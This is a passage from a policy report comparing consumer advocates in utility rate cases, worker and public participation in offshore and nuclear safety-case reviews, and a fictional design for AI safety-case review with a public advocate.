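Fremeth and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each state with itself before and after it created an advocate. But 16 of their 33 states with advocates had created them before 1980, when the data begin, so those states have no earlier years for comparison. Another 13 created theirs between 1980 and 1984, shortly before allowed returns began a long decline nationwide. The researchers controlled for interest rates, which explain much of that decline, but their published tables show no separate controls for each year.

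They also tried an instrumental variable, one that predicts whether a state has an advocate but should not affect returns in any other way. They used whether the state had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government and takes no part in rate cases. This increased the estimated effect to 0.83 percentage points. But they expected ombudsmen to predict advocates because both reflect pro-consumer feeling in a state, which could lower returns by itself. The study is fairly good evidence that advocates reduce returns, but weaker evidence of how much.

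### Settlements in Florida

Stephen Littlechild, a former head of Britain's electricity regulator, studied only Florida to avoid comparing states. Jack Shreve was Public Counsel there for more than 25 years. Littlechild examined 233 cases affecting utilities' revenue between 1976 and 2002. In 93 of them, the commission reviewed whether a utility earned too much. Shreve's office settled 29 of these, for an average price reduction of $49.6 million, compared with $6.7 million in the other 64. In another 82 cases, the utility asked for an increase. The office settled only six of these, and those utilities got about 35 per cent of what they requested, compared with 52 per cent in the rest.

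Shreve could choose which cases to settle, and he may have picked those where the most money was at stake or the company's arguments were weakest, so the averages do not prove that settling produced larger reductions. In 1988, after talks with the telephone company Southern Bell failed, the commission ordered a reduction worth more than $290 million, by far the largest until then.

In a second study, *The Bird in Hand* (2007), Littlechild tried to work out what would have happened without the settlements. He reviewed the official records of 14 electricity settlements, which saved customers more than $3 billion in total, and judged that up to three quarters of the savings might not have occurred without them. He acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

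The hardest case to classify was a 1999 settlement with Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest electricity company. It cut prices by $350 million a year and gave customers refunds averaging another $73 million. The commission's staff had calculated that a reduction of $515 million to $556 million was possible. Littlechild replied that nobody had tested those figures at a hearing, that a full case would have taken 8 to 12 months, and that the commission had recently let FPL use its excess earnings to write down assets instead of cutting prices. He also argued that the commission could have rejected the settlement if it expected to do better. That last argument is weak because, as he noted himself, approving a settlement protects a commission from criticism and lawsuits.

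The parties did not settle mainly to save legal costs. FPL put those savings at $1 million for its 2002 settlement, which included price reductions worth about $1 billion over four years. A settlement could include terms that the commission was unlikely to order, such as giving customers a share of revenue above a set level. But *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation*, also using Florida data, estimated that the advocate and the companies both gave more weight to the immediate price change than to its longer-term effects.

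Settlements can also leave the advocate out. In 2025 FPL agreed new prices with a group of large customers including Walmart, and the commission approved an increase of about $7 billion over four years (opponents put it at $8.9 billion). Walt Trierweiler, the current Public Counsel, objects that the companies that signed represent fewer than 1 per cent of customers and protected themselves at the expense of households and small businesses (Meszaros, 2026, *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*). The commission called the agreement a "balanced resolution" with protections for customers (Legal Newsline, 2026, *Power & Light rate hike challenged at Fla. Supreme Court*).

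Trierweiler has asked the state's supreme court to send the case back. The court may well refuse, since in 2014 it upheld an earlier settlement between FPL and large users over the Public Counsel's objection. His position is also awkward because the companies that signed are his clients too. Consumer groups sometimes disagree with the advocate as well. In 2013 the Public Counsel signed a settlement with Duke Energy over a closed nuclear plant and another that was never built. WFSU (2013) reported that several other consumer advocates urged the commission to delay its decision.

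### Weaker and stronger powers

Some advocates can only give advice, while others can force a regulator to answer them. The table compares four existing arrangements and one proposal.

| Advocate | Access to information | What it can do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Public Counsel | The utility's documents and commission files | Cross-examine, settle and appeal | Base its decision on the evidence |
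| Britain's Financial Services Consumer Panel | What the regulator shares | Advise and publish its views | Consider the advice and publish responses from time to time |
| British groups with the right to make super-complaints | What they can gather themselves | Complain about harm to consumers in a market | Publish a reasoned response within 90 days |
| SEC's Investor Advocate | The SEC's documents | Make recommendations and report to Congress | Respond formally within three months |
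| The proposed Sentinel | Any information it needs from regulators | Publish a yearly assessment | Hand over the information |

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, must maintain a Consumer Panel and consider its representations. The authority appoints the members, but the Treasury must approve the chair. A 2000 law required the regulator to give the panel written reasons whenever it disagreed. In 2012, Parliament replaced this with a looser duty to publish responses from time to time, so the regulator no longer has to answer each objection when the panel raises it.

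Since 2002, consumer groups chosen by the British government have been able to make super-complaints that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. These are harder to ignore than ordinary complaints. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made one about payment protection insurance, which lenders often sold to borrowers who could never have claimed on it. After a long investigation, the competition authorities banned lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan.

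A regulator can still decline to act, but it has to say so publicly and explain why. The European Commission has no such duty when its scientific panel sends an alert about an AI model. A deadline would improve that system, though 90 days would be too long if the developer planned to release the model the following week.

In *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011), the American legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz describe a broader category, the regulatory contrarian, which is attached to a regulator and independent enough to criticise it publicly but has no power to make rules. They argue that such critics help regulation adapt as an industry changes. The SEC's Investor Advocate, which Congress created in 2010, fits this description. The SEC's chair appoints the advocate, but the commissioners cannot review the advocate's reports before Congress receives them.

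After the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Ross Levine proposed a body called the Sentinel, but Congress did not create it. He argued that regulators had kept harmful policies in place even after learning of the harm, so giving them more powers would not be enough. The Sentinel would be able to demand any information it needed to judge financial regulation from the public's point of view. It would have no authority over banks or regulators, and its only duty would be to report to the legislature and the government each year.

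Companies would have little reason to seek favours from a body like this, because it could not approve anything. But a regulator could ignore its reports unless legislators or journalists took them up. The body could notice if an AI regulator gradually began accepting weaker evidence, which an advocate focused on a single case might miss, but it could not delay a particular release while someone examined a flaw.

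### Paying for an advocate

The funding sources NCEP lists for American utility advocates are state budgets, fees on utility bills, members' dues, donations and intervenor compensation, which pays outside groups for taking part in a case. Whoever controls the funding has some power over the advocate.

A compulsory levy makes the industry pay for its own scrutiny. Utilities spread the cost over millions of customers, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so each would notice its share and have a reason to lobby for a smaller one. If the regulator collected the levy and set the advocate's budget, it could also punish the advocate's criticism by cutting that budget. A law could prevent this by fixing the advocate's budget at, say, a tenth of the regulator's, roughly the ratio Littlechild found in Florida. The regulator then couldn't cut the advocate's budget without cutting its own.

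Funding the advocate through general taxation makes it less dependent on the industry and more dependent on politicians. A legislature that dislikes the advocate's cases can cut the budget the following year. In Florida, legislators also appoint the Public Counsel, one year at a time.

Politicians can weaken an advocate without cutting its budget. In 2004 South Carolina took utility cases away from its consumer advocate and gave them to a new office, which had to balance customers' interests against economic development and the utilities' financial health. The state restored the advocate's role in 2018, after two utilities abandoned a pair of nuclear reactors on which they had spent about $9 billion.

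Grants and dues can free an advocate from industry and government, but they are less reliable. A foundation may lose interest or want the advocate to focus on the risks it cares about most. A donor who owns shares in one developer might prefer scrutiny of its rivals. Dues favour groups with wealthy members. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation in energy cases, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

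Intervenor compensation can help poorer groups, but they often have to spend the money before they can be repaid. Suppose a group needs $400,000 for experts and there is a 50% chance that the regulator will later judge its contribution useful enough to repay. The group must be able to risk losing the full $400,000, and it has a reason to avoid arguments that would annoy the regulator.

A levy set by formula for several years seems the safest main source of funding for an AI advocate. Grants could pay for extra research, as long as the advocate disclosed the donors.

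### What would change for AI

Utility advocates argue about prices and can sometimes correct a mistake later, but no refund could make up for a disaster caused by an AI system. After the 2024 hurricanes, Florida's commission let FPL collect a provisional $1.2 billion for repairs. In 2026, FPL and the Public Counsel agreed on the actual cost, and customers were due about $80 million back, as CBS News' *FPL customers will see 1 month of lower bills* reported.

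It would also be much harder to tell whether an AI advocate was doing any good. Suppose an advocate halved the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of a decade with no accident would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the advocate had helped. An advocate who wanted to look successful might concentrate on visible concessions, as utility advocates may do with immediate price cuts.

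Nearly all utility customers want lower bills, although FPL's customers disagree about who should pay them. People affected by frontier AI may not agree on whether a release should be faster or slower. A legislature could tell the advocate to speak only for people who would bear the harm, because the developer already has a strong incentive to argue for the benefits. The advocate would then have a clear task, but its opposition to a release would not be evidence that the public as a whole opposed it. If a citizens' assembly had already recommended a limit on risk, the advocate could base its arguments on that instead of guessing what people wanted.

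An advocate's influence depends as much on the law that binds the regulator as on the advocate's own powers. Fremeth and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in Britain, where regulators can decide without accounting for what an advocate has told them. An AI regulator with wide discretion to call a model "acceptably safe" could likewise ignore the advocate. To get closer to the American results, a legislature would have to make the regulator answer the advocate's main objections in writing and let a court check whether the answers had a basis in the evidence.

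Developers might also try to avoid reviews in which they would face an advocate, as utilities seem to do when they postpone price requests. A utility that waits must keep charging its old prices, but a developer might avoid review more easily by describing a new model as a minor update to one the regulator had already approved. An advocate would need the right to challenge that description and ask for a full review.

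Settlement could be useful for some parts of a safety case. A developer might agree to release a model in stages, or to monitor it more closely, if the advocate dropped an appeal. But the two sides cannot compromise on whether a model helps people make a pathogen, as they could on a sum of money. The advocate would also be bargaining over the safety of people who had not agreed to the terms, so other groups should be able to object before the regulator approves a settlement.

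An AI advocate would probably need more money than a utility advocate. In Florida in the early 2000s, a party could hire an expert witness on a few issues for $5,000 to $10,000, and full representation in a large case cost up to about $500,000. Many of the people who can test a frontier model work for developers and would cost far more to hire. Electric utilities went through a review once every 3.6 years on average, whereas a frontier developer may release several models in one year. An office of 15 people could not contest them all and would do better to focus on the first model to reach a new level of capability.

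## Outsiders in the review of offshore and nuclear safety cases

Utility advocates argue mainly about money, but offshore and nuclear safety reviews are about preventing deadly accidents. Operators of oil platforms and nuclear reactors have to persuade a regulator that they have done enough to prevent them. In Britain they do this with safety cases, and other countries require documents with a similar purpose. Workers or neighbours can take part in some of these reviews, but seldom with a utility advocate's powers.

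### Piper Alpha and the change of regulator

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Leaking fuel exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas that fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

The Department of Energy regulated offshore safety at the time, but it also promoted oil production. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again a year later, weeks before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). They had missed obvious faults, partly because the department had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance.

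In 1980 an official committee recommended that the Department of Energy keep control of offshore safety. Its two union members dissented in writing and asked the government to give the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplaces on land. The government followed the majority.

Cullen's report of November 1990 reached the same conclusion as the dissenters had ten years earlier, calling for a single offshore safety regulator. According to Barrell (1992), the government immediately accepted all 106 of the report's recommendations. HSE took over offshore safety regulation in 1991. The change removed a conflict of interest, but it did not give outsiders a part in reviewing individual platforms.

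### Offshore safety cases and the workforce

Regulations that took effect in 1993 required each operator to identify the major hazards on its installation, describe how it managed them and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE's assessors challenged the operator's assumptions, and no installation could operate without an accepted safety case. Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath* notes that HSE had accepted one for every installation by November 1995.

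Operators did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a programme of later work, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Someone then had to check that they did the work. An inspector might visit occasionally, but the people living on a platform would know whether its new equipment had arrived.

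Offshore workers have elected safety representatives since 1989. The representatives can inspect the installation, investigate accidents and speak to HSE inspectors, and the operator must consult them when it prepares or revises a safety case. A 1992 law protects them from dismissal for doing this work. But they have no vote on whether HSE accepts the case and no special right of appeal if it does.

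Many workers seem to have had little influence on safety cases. Risktec lists excessive complexity and a lack of workforce involvement among the early problems. Ships and Oil's *Practical safety case development* claims that workers often know a safety case exists only if they have access to the installation manager's office. These are practitioners' impressions, not survey results. Still, Steinzor cites a consultant's estimate that the safety case for a medium-sized platform is 390 to 610 pages long, which few representatives could study properly alongside their ordinary jobs.

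### Seats for unions and employers at HSE

Unions are also consulted on appointments to HSE's board. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, as amended, the board has a chair and seven to twelve other members. The minister appoints three members after consulting employers' organisations, three after consulting employees' organisations and one after consulting organisations that represent local authorities. The minister may add up to four more, and Britain's nuclear regulator may appoint one of its own board members to HSE's board.

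Therefore, neither employers nor employees can outvote the rest of the board. The board deals mainly with strategy and leaves safety cases to HSE's specialists. Its employee members could press for more offshore inspections, but they would not normally decide whether a particular platform was safe.

The law requires the minister to consult employees' organisations but does not require the minister to accept their candidates. In 2016 the government gave an employee seat to Susan Johnson, a former chief executive of a fire service and a former director of the bakery chain Greggs. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, protested. It told Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, that the government had neither consulted it nor advertised that seat. The government replied that it had advertised the board appointments widely, including to organisations representing employees,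 and had met its legal duty.

Hazards added that all but one of the board's 11 members came from an employer background, which seems overstated because another member, Jonathan Baume, had led a union for senior civil servants. But even on the government's account, a minister could fill a seat meant for workers with someone the main union federation did not recognise as representing workers.

The public could also see less of the board's work. According to Hazards, HSE held ten board meetings in public in 2010 and planned only two for 2016.

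### Norway's three-way cooperation

Norway gives unions a larger part in offshore regulation. Its worst offshore accident was in 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The offshore regulator, now called Havtil, discusses proposed rules with unions and employers in a permanent forum. It discusses wider safety questions with them in a second permanent forum, the Safety Forum, which dates from 2001.

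In the late 1990s, unions and companies disagreed about whether offshore work was becoming more dangerous. The regulator responded with a regular study of risk that combines records of accidents and near misses with a large survey of workers. Both sides now use the same figures, though they can still disagree about what to do.

Elected safety delegates on each installation can stop work that they believe puts lives in immediate danger, and the work stays stopped until the regulator decides whether it may continue. This power is much stronger than a right to comment on a document, and it suits people who are present when the danger appears.

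Cooperation has not always produced firm regulation. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised the regulator for being slow to use its stronger powers and for not always checking that companies had corrected the faults it found. If unions, companies and officials meet regularly for years, all three may become reluctant to spoil the relationship.

### Steinzor's case against importing the British system

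In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins notes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that the presidential commission investigating the disaster recommended an American system similar to the North Sea safety case. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thought this would be a mistake.

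Steinzor objected first to the secrecy of British safety cases. Only the operator's managers, their consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative could read a complete one. In the United States, by contrast, anyone can read a factory's Clean Air Act permit. Steinzor wanted compliance documents to be open to public interest groups, government auditors, insurers and investors, who could then hold operators to account. The secrecy also prevented her from finding out how good the British safety cases were.

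Steinzor's second objection was that the United States had too few officials to review the documents. The American regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) put the ratio at one inspector to 56 installations, compared with one to three in Britain. To match Britain, the United States would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors, and she saw no prospect that Congress would pay for them.

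She also thought Britain tolerated too much risk. HSE's guidance treated a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most an offshore worker should face, or about 4.4 per cent over a 45-year career. Operators must reduce the risk further where that is reasonably practicable. The highest comparable risk she found in American workplace rules, for exposure to benzene, was about 1 per cent over the same period.

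Her argument about money is less convincing. She wrote that British operators did not have to spend more than £1 million (then about $1.58 million) to save a life, far less than the $8.8 million the EPA used. But by her own account, the guidance generally multiplied the value of a life by six, which gives £6 million (roughly $9.5 million), more than the EPA's figure.

Steinzor's best evidence came from a 2007 HSE report on inspections of 100 North Sea installations. More than half had physical plant in poor condition, and systems meant to keep gas out of the compartments where workers would shelter failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. HSE had accepted safety cases for installations like these, so acceptance did not guarantee that operators would maintain the equipment. But HSE also found and published these faults, which a thoroughly captured regulator would probably not have done.

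Steinzor wanted the government to require the best available safety equipment, train workers to use it, and bring civil and criminal cases against negligent companies, rather than rely on safety cases.

### What the regime's defenders reply

Supporters told the Los Angeles Times that writing a safety case forces companies to think harder about worst-case accidents and keep improving their equipment. They also point out that Britain had no disaster in the North Sea on the scale of Piper Alpha in the two decades after 1988. William Reilly, who co-chaired the American commission, said the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times the North Sea's, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*.

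Steinzor's own figures, which drilling contractors supplied voluntarily to their trade association, partly support him. From 2007 to 2009, five of these contractors' workers died in American waters and one in European waters, over similar numbers of hours worked. With so few deaths, even this large difference in the rate could easily be luck. If both places had been equally dangerous, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that no more than one of the six deaths happened in European waters. Injuries that kept people off work were more common in European waters in all three years.

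Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, went further than Steinzor and wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who had worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, replied that the published North Sea data did not support this claim.

He may well be right, but that would not show that safety cases made the North Sea safer. Britain changed its regulator, its rules and its workers' rights within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate. The offshore record therefore does little to fill the gap that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in the evidence for safety cases generally.

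A good safety record would not answer the objection to keeping safety cases secret either. Operators might write more candidly if rivals and campaigners could not read the result, and a full description of a platform's weak points could help a saboteur. These are reasons to withhold some passages, but they hardly justify withholding a whole document of several hundred pages.

The United States eventually compromised by requiring offshore companies to run safety management systems, which Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, describes as mimicking many principles of the North Sea safety case. But an American operator can start work without the regulator accepting its plan, so outsiders have no equivalent decision to contest.

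### How the public takes part in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have given people outside the industry more formal ways to take part. France, Britain and the United States have each chosen a different method.

| | French local information commissions | British reactor design assessment | US licensing hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Local politicians, environmental groups, unions and experts | Anyone | People whose interests a licence could affect, usually neighbours |
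| When | Throughout a plant's life | Before construction, often before the choice of site | After a company applies for a licence or a change to one |
| What they see | Information from the operator and regulator | Published design and safety documents, without secret material | The application and documents the parties disclose |
| What they can do | Commission studies and give advice | Send comments | Present evidence, challenge the applicant and appeal |

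France has a local information commission for every major nuclear site. The first began work at Fessenheim, near the German border, in 1977, and a 2006 law gave the commissions a firm legal basis. Local and regional politicians hold at least half the seats. Environmental groups hold at least a tenth, trade unions at least a tenth, and experts and business representatives together at least a tenth. The operator and the regulator must give a commission the information it needs, though they can withhold some secrets.

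A commission can also hire its own experts, order studies of local people's health and have laboratories measure radioactivity around the plant, so it does not have to rely on the operator's tests. But it can only advise, and most commissions have small budgets. Many of the politicians also represent towns that depend on the plant for jobs and tax revenue.

In Britain, the nuclear regulator and the Environment Agency can assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The company behind the design publishes most of its design and safety documents on a website, leaving out security details and commercial secrets. Anyone can send in comments or questions, which the company answers, and the regulators can read both. The Environment Agency also holds a formal consultation on its provisional findings. This process is open to far more people than a French commission,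 but nobody who comments has a right to question the company's experts in person or to see the withheld evidence.

American hearings are closer to a trial. To take part, a person or group must show that the licence could affect them, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally presumes for people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor. They must also identify a specific fault in the application and support their claim with facts or expert opinion, typically within 60 days. A panel of three judges, usually including technical experts, then hears evidence from the applicant, the commission's staff and the objectors.

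These requirements prevent vague complaints from delaying a licence, but because of them objectors need experts and lawyers from the beginning. Congress has barred the commission from paying for them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and streamline its hearings.

### Decisions that outsiders influenced

American objectors have occasionally changed the result. In January 1984 a licensing panel refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois, after a local League of Women Voters and other groups challenged the application. The panel lacked confidence in the company's checks on its contractors' work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, the company presented the results of extensive reinspections, and the panel allowed the plant to open that October. The objectors had obtained a more thorough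 check of the plant's construction.

The San Onofre plant in California shut down in 2012 after new steam generators wore out much faster than expected. Its owner wanted to restart one reactor at 70 per cent power without a full licensing hearing. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the restart would amount to changing the licence, and in May 2013 a panel agreed. Less than a month later the owner closed the plant for good, citing uncertainty about when or whether it could restart. The worn generators were the underlying problem, but the prospect of a hearing made waiting more expensive.

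The influence of French commissions is harder to isolate. The commission at Fessenheim hired independent scientists to examine the plant's ten-yearly safety inspections. In 2011 the regulator allowed one reactor to keep running only if the operator thickened the concrete base beneath it. Critics had long worried about the base. But the regulator's technical advisers had also studied it, and they might have reached the same conclusion on their own.

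One of the most important changes in Britain came from the regulator's own staff rather than from public comments. In 2009 they objected that the control and safety systems in the EPR, a French reactor design, depended too much on each other, and the designers added a backup that did not use computers. This example supports the case for funding expert officials first.

Outsiders may have had more influence on the British standard of safety than on any single design. The public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and objectors cross-examined the industry's witnesses. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended approval but also said that HSE should publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable for workers and the public, so that people could discuss them. HSE did so in 1988, which later allowed Steinzor to criticise its ceiling for workers of 1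 in 1,000 a year.

These well-known cases probably make outside participation look more effective than it usually is. Most American hearings end with a licence, though nobody can tell how often a company improved its application beforehand because it expected a challenge.

### An independent adviser who did not read the reports

An outside check can also fail completely. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

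BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how all three missed the danger.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

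Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who shared that assumption would see little reason to read hundreds of pages confirming it. QinetiQ was a separate company with its own experts, but it did not ask for the reports, even though it had the access that public representatives usually lack.

The aircraft's crews and engineers might have asked better questions. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that none of them had helped to write the safety case and that very few knew it existed. He recommended giving them a major role in future. He also wanted the documents to be shorter, and to be called "risk cases" because the term "safety case" leads writers to assume that the system is safe and then look for supporting evidence.

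Checking that everyone had followed procedure would not have been enough. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry, also led by Cullen, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, delivered at a conference marking 25 years since Piper Alpha, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned that consensus can give false comfort and praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room".

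Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. A public representative could be the awkward person he had in mind, but would have to study the evidence. One who only attended meetings and signed papers could make a bad safety case look more trustworthy, as QinetiQ did.

### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Haddon-Cave quotes the RAF commander Sir Clive Loader, who wrote that air and ground crews know most about how their aircraft operate and have the greatest personal interest in safety. Oil workers similarly know their platform and could die in an accident on it. In frontier AI, the people with the knowledge and the people in danger are mostly different. A developer's engineers may know a model well, but they face little more danger from it than anyone else does, and some own shares that could rise in value when the company releases it.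 A hospital patient may never have heard of the model, but could suffer if it helped someone disable the hospital's computers.

Staff could still provide valuable evidence. An engineer may know that the team abandoned an important test, just as an oil worker may know that a valve sticks. But an elected staff representative, like the union representative on Jayapal's proposed company boards, would represent employees rather than the public.

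Distance from a data centre does not identify the people at risk from AI. A reactor's neighbours can find one another, join a local commission and learn about the plant over decades. People who live beside a data centre put up with its noise and demand for electricity, but a cyber-attack or an engineered epidemic could harm people on another continent. An AI regulator could not use anything like the American 50-mile presumption to decide who may object. It could let anyone comment, as Britain does with reactor designs, but then nobody would have a particular duty to read the documents.

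AI systems also change much faster than reactors or offshore installations. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a few years of assessment are short by comparison. A British offshore safety case can last as long as the installation, with a review at least every five years. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so an inquiry as long as Sizewell B's could end after the developer had withdrawn the model.

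Frequent changes also make old evidence less reliable. Most of what reviewers learned about an oil platform still holds after the company replaces one pump, but further training may change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the training's purpose. Outsiders would then need to know which tests the developer had repeated on the new version and which results it had carried over from the old one.

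## Running a safety-case review with a public representative

Suppose a fictional developer, Fellside, wants to release a fictional model, Tarn, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. By law, a developer may release a frontier model only after a regulator has accepted its safety case. The regulator has 30 days to decide, and a public advocate has a right to take part. The legislature has also ruled that a model may not create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyber-attack that kills 100 or more people.

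Fellside's safety case is 600 pages long and makes two main claims. One is that Tarn cannot break into a hospital's network by itself, because it failed all ten of Fellside's tests. The other is that criminals could use Tarn to find flaws in hospital software, but that the chance of a deadly attack would be only 1 in 20,000 a year, because hospitals would repair each flaw within ten days.

| Day | Step |
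|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator announces the review |
| 2–4 | The advocate receives the file |
| 4–10 | The advocate questions Fellside |
| 5–18 | Independent testers examine Tarn |
| 19 | The regulator records a provisional decision under seal |
| 20 | The advocate submits written objections |
| 26 | The regulator publishes its decision and reasons |
| 28 | The time for an appeal runs out |
| 30 | A judge decides whether any appeal should hold up the release |

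The 30 days have a real counterpart in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's order on voluntary reviews, which lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Just Security points out that it also does not expressly state the purpose of the 30 days, so an outsider would have no standard for judging the result. In Tarn's case, the legal limit provides that standard.

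### Notice

The regulator could announce the review publicly or tell only the advocate. A public announcement would let people with relevant knowledge, such as hospital security staff, come forward. Fellside might object that it would also warn competitors that Tarn was coming. The regulator could name only the developer and the kind of risk under review, though competitors could still guess the launch date from the 30-day limit.

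The advocate is most likely to hear about the review too late, after Fellside and the regulator have agreed on which tests to run. Early contact between Fellside and the regulator has advantages, and Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts of safety cases. But the advocate should be told about Fellside's first meeting with the regulator, while there is still time to suggest a different test.

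American officials have told outsiders very little about their own reviews. The Next Web reported in August that they had classified the tests of a model's hacking skills and the threshold at which a model needs review. They also withheld the framework for the reviews, although it was not classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

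Groups that rarely agree, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the government to publish the terms of its reviews, according to The Next Web. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the attack tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. An advocate could then notice when a developer released a model without a review it should have had.

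### Access to the file

On day 2 the regulator should give the advocate its whole file rather than a summary. A summary is quicker to read and less damaging if it leaks, but it will leave out any problem the regulator has missed.

American litigants who withhold privileged documents normally have to list them, and a safety-case law could require a similar index. Fellside's index lists every test it ran and the 12 documents it wants to keep from the advocate as trade secrets. An independent adjudicator reads the 12 and orders Fellside to hand over nine by day 4. The advocate can tell the public that three remain secret.

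Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, released in October 2026, would require developers to give "qualified testers and auditors" the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A law based on it should also name the public advocate, because a developer could argue that an advocate is neither a tester nor an auditor.

### Four ways to handle secrets

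Some of Tarn's file describes training methods that rivals would like to copy, and some of it explains how to attack hospitals. The regulator could use four arrangements to protect this material.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone, in outline | Conclusions, conditions and a list of tests | The writer chooses what to leave out |
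| Confidentiality ring | Named lawyers and experts | Trade secrets | Members cannot consult anyone outside |
| Security clearance | People the government has vetted | Attack methods and classified results | The government decides who may look |
| Secure reading room | Authorised readers, under supervision | Documents that nobody should copy | Reading is slow and analysis is difficult |

Courts in England use confidentiality rings when a company has to disclose commercial secrets to an opponent. Only the people named in the court's order, often outside lawyers and independent experts, may read the documents, and anyone who breaks the terms may be in contempt of court. American courts do much the same with protective orders. For Tarn, the ring could consist of the advocate's lawyer and two engineers. Fellside might worry that an engineer would later take its methods to a competitor. A one-year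 ban on working for competitors would reduce that risk but would also make engineers harder to recruit.

A promise to a court to keep material confidential is not enough protection for instructions on attacking a hospital, because a leak could do harm that no penalty would undo. Anyone who reads them would need security clearance. Vetting can take months, so the advocate's staff would have to obtain clearance before any review began. The government could silence a critic by refusing or withdrawing clearance, so a judge should be able to overturn either decision.

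A reading room controls where people read, so it can be combined with clearance or a ring. From early 2016, members of the German parliament could read drafts of a trade agreement being negotiated between the European Union and the United States, but only in a supervised room and without their phones. Greenpeace published leaked drafts that May. At 20 pages an hour, one person would need 30 hours to read Tarn's file, and would not find a pattern in thousands of test logs just by reading them. The room therefore needs a computer on which the advocate's engineers can analyse the data.

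The American framework includes limits on staff access, secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Logs help investigators trace a leak, but a log of the advocate's reading would also show Fellside which weaknesses the advocate was pursuing. An independent custodian should keep the log and open it only if something leaks.

### Answering to people who cannot see the evidence

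Britain has had a similar difficulty with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent people excluded from hearings in their own cases. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects restricted by control orders must know enough of the case against them to give their special advocates effective instructions.

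Tarn's advocate can take instructions before reading any secrets. On day 1 the advocate asks hospitals, patients and anyone else interested what worries them, then publishes a list of their questions. After reading the file, the advocate answers each one publicly with "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "unable to tell". If a "not satisfied" might point criminals towards a weakness, the advocate could withhold it until Fellside had fixed the problem.

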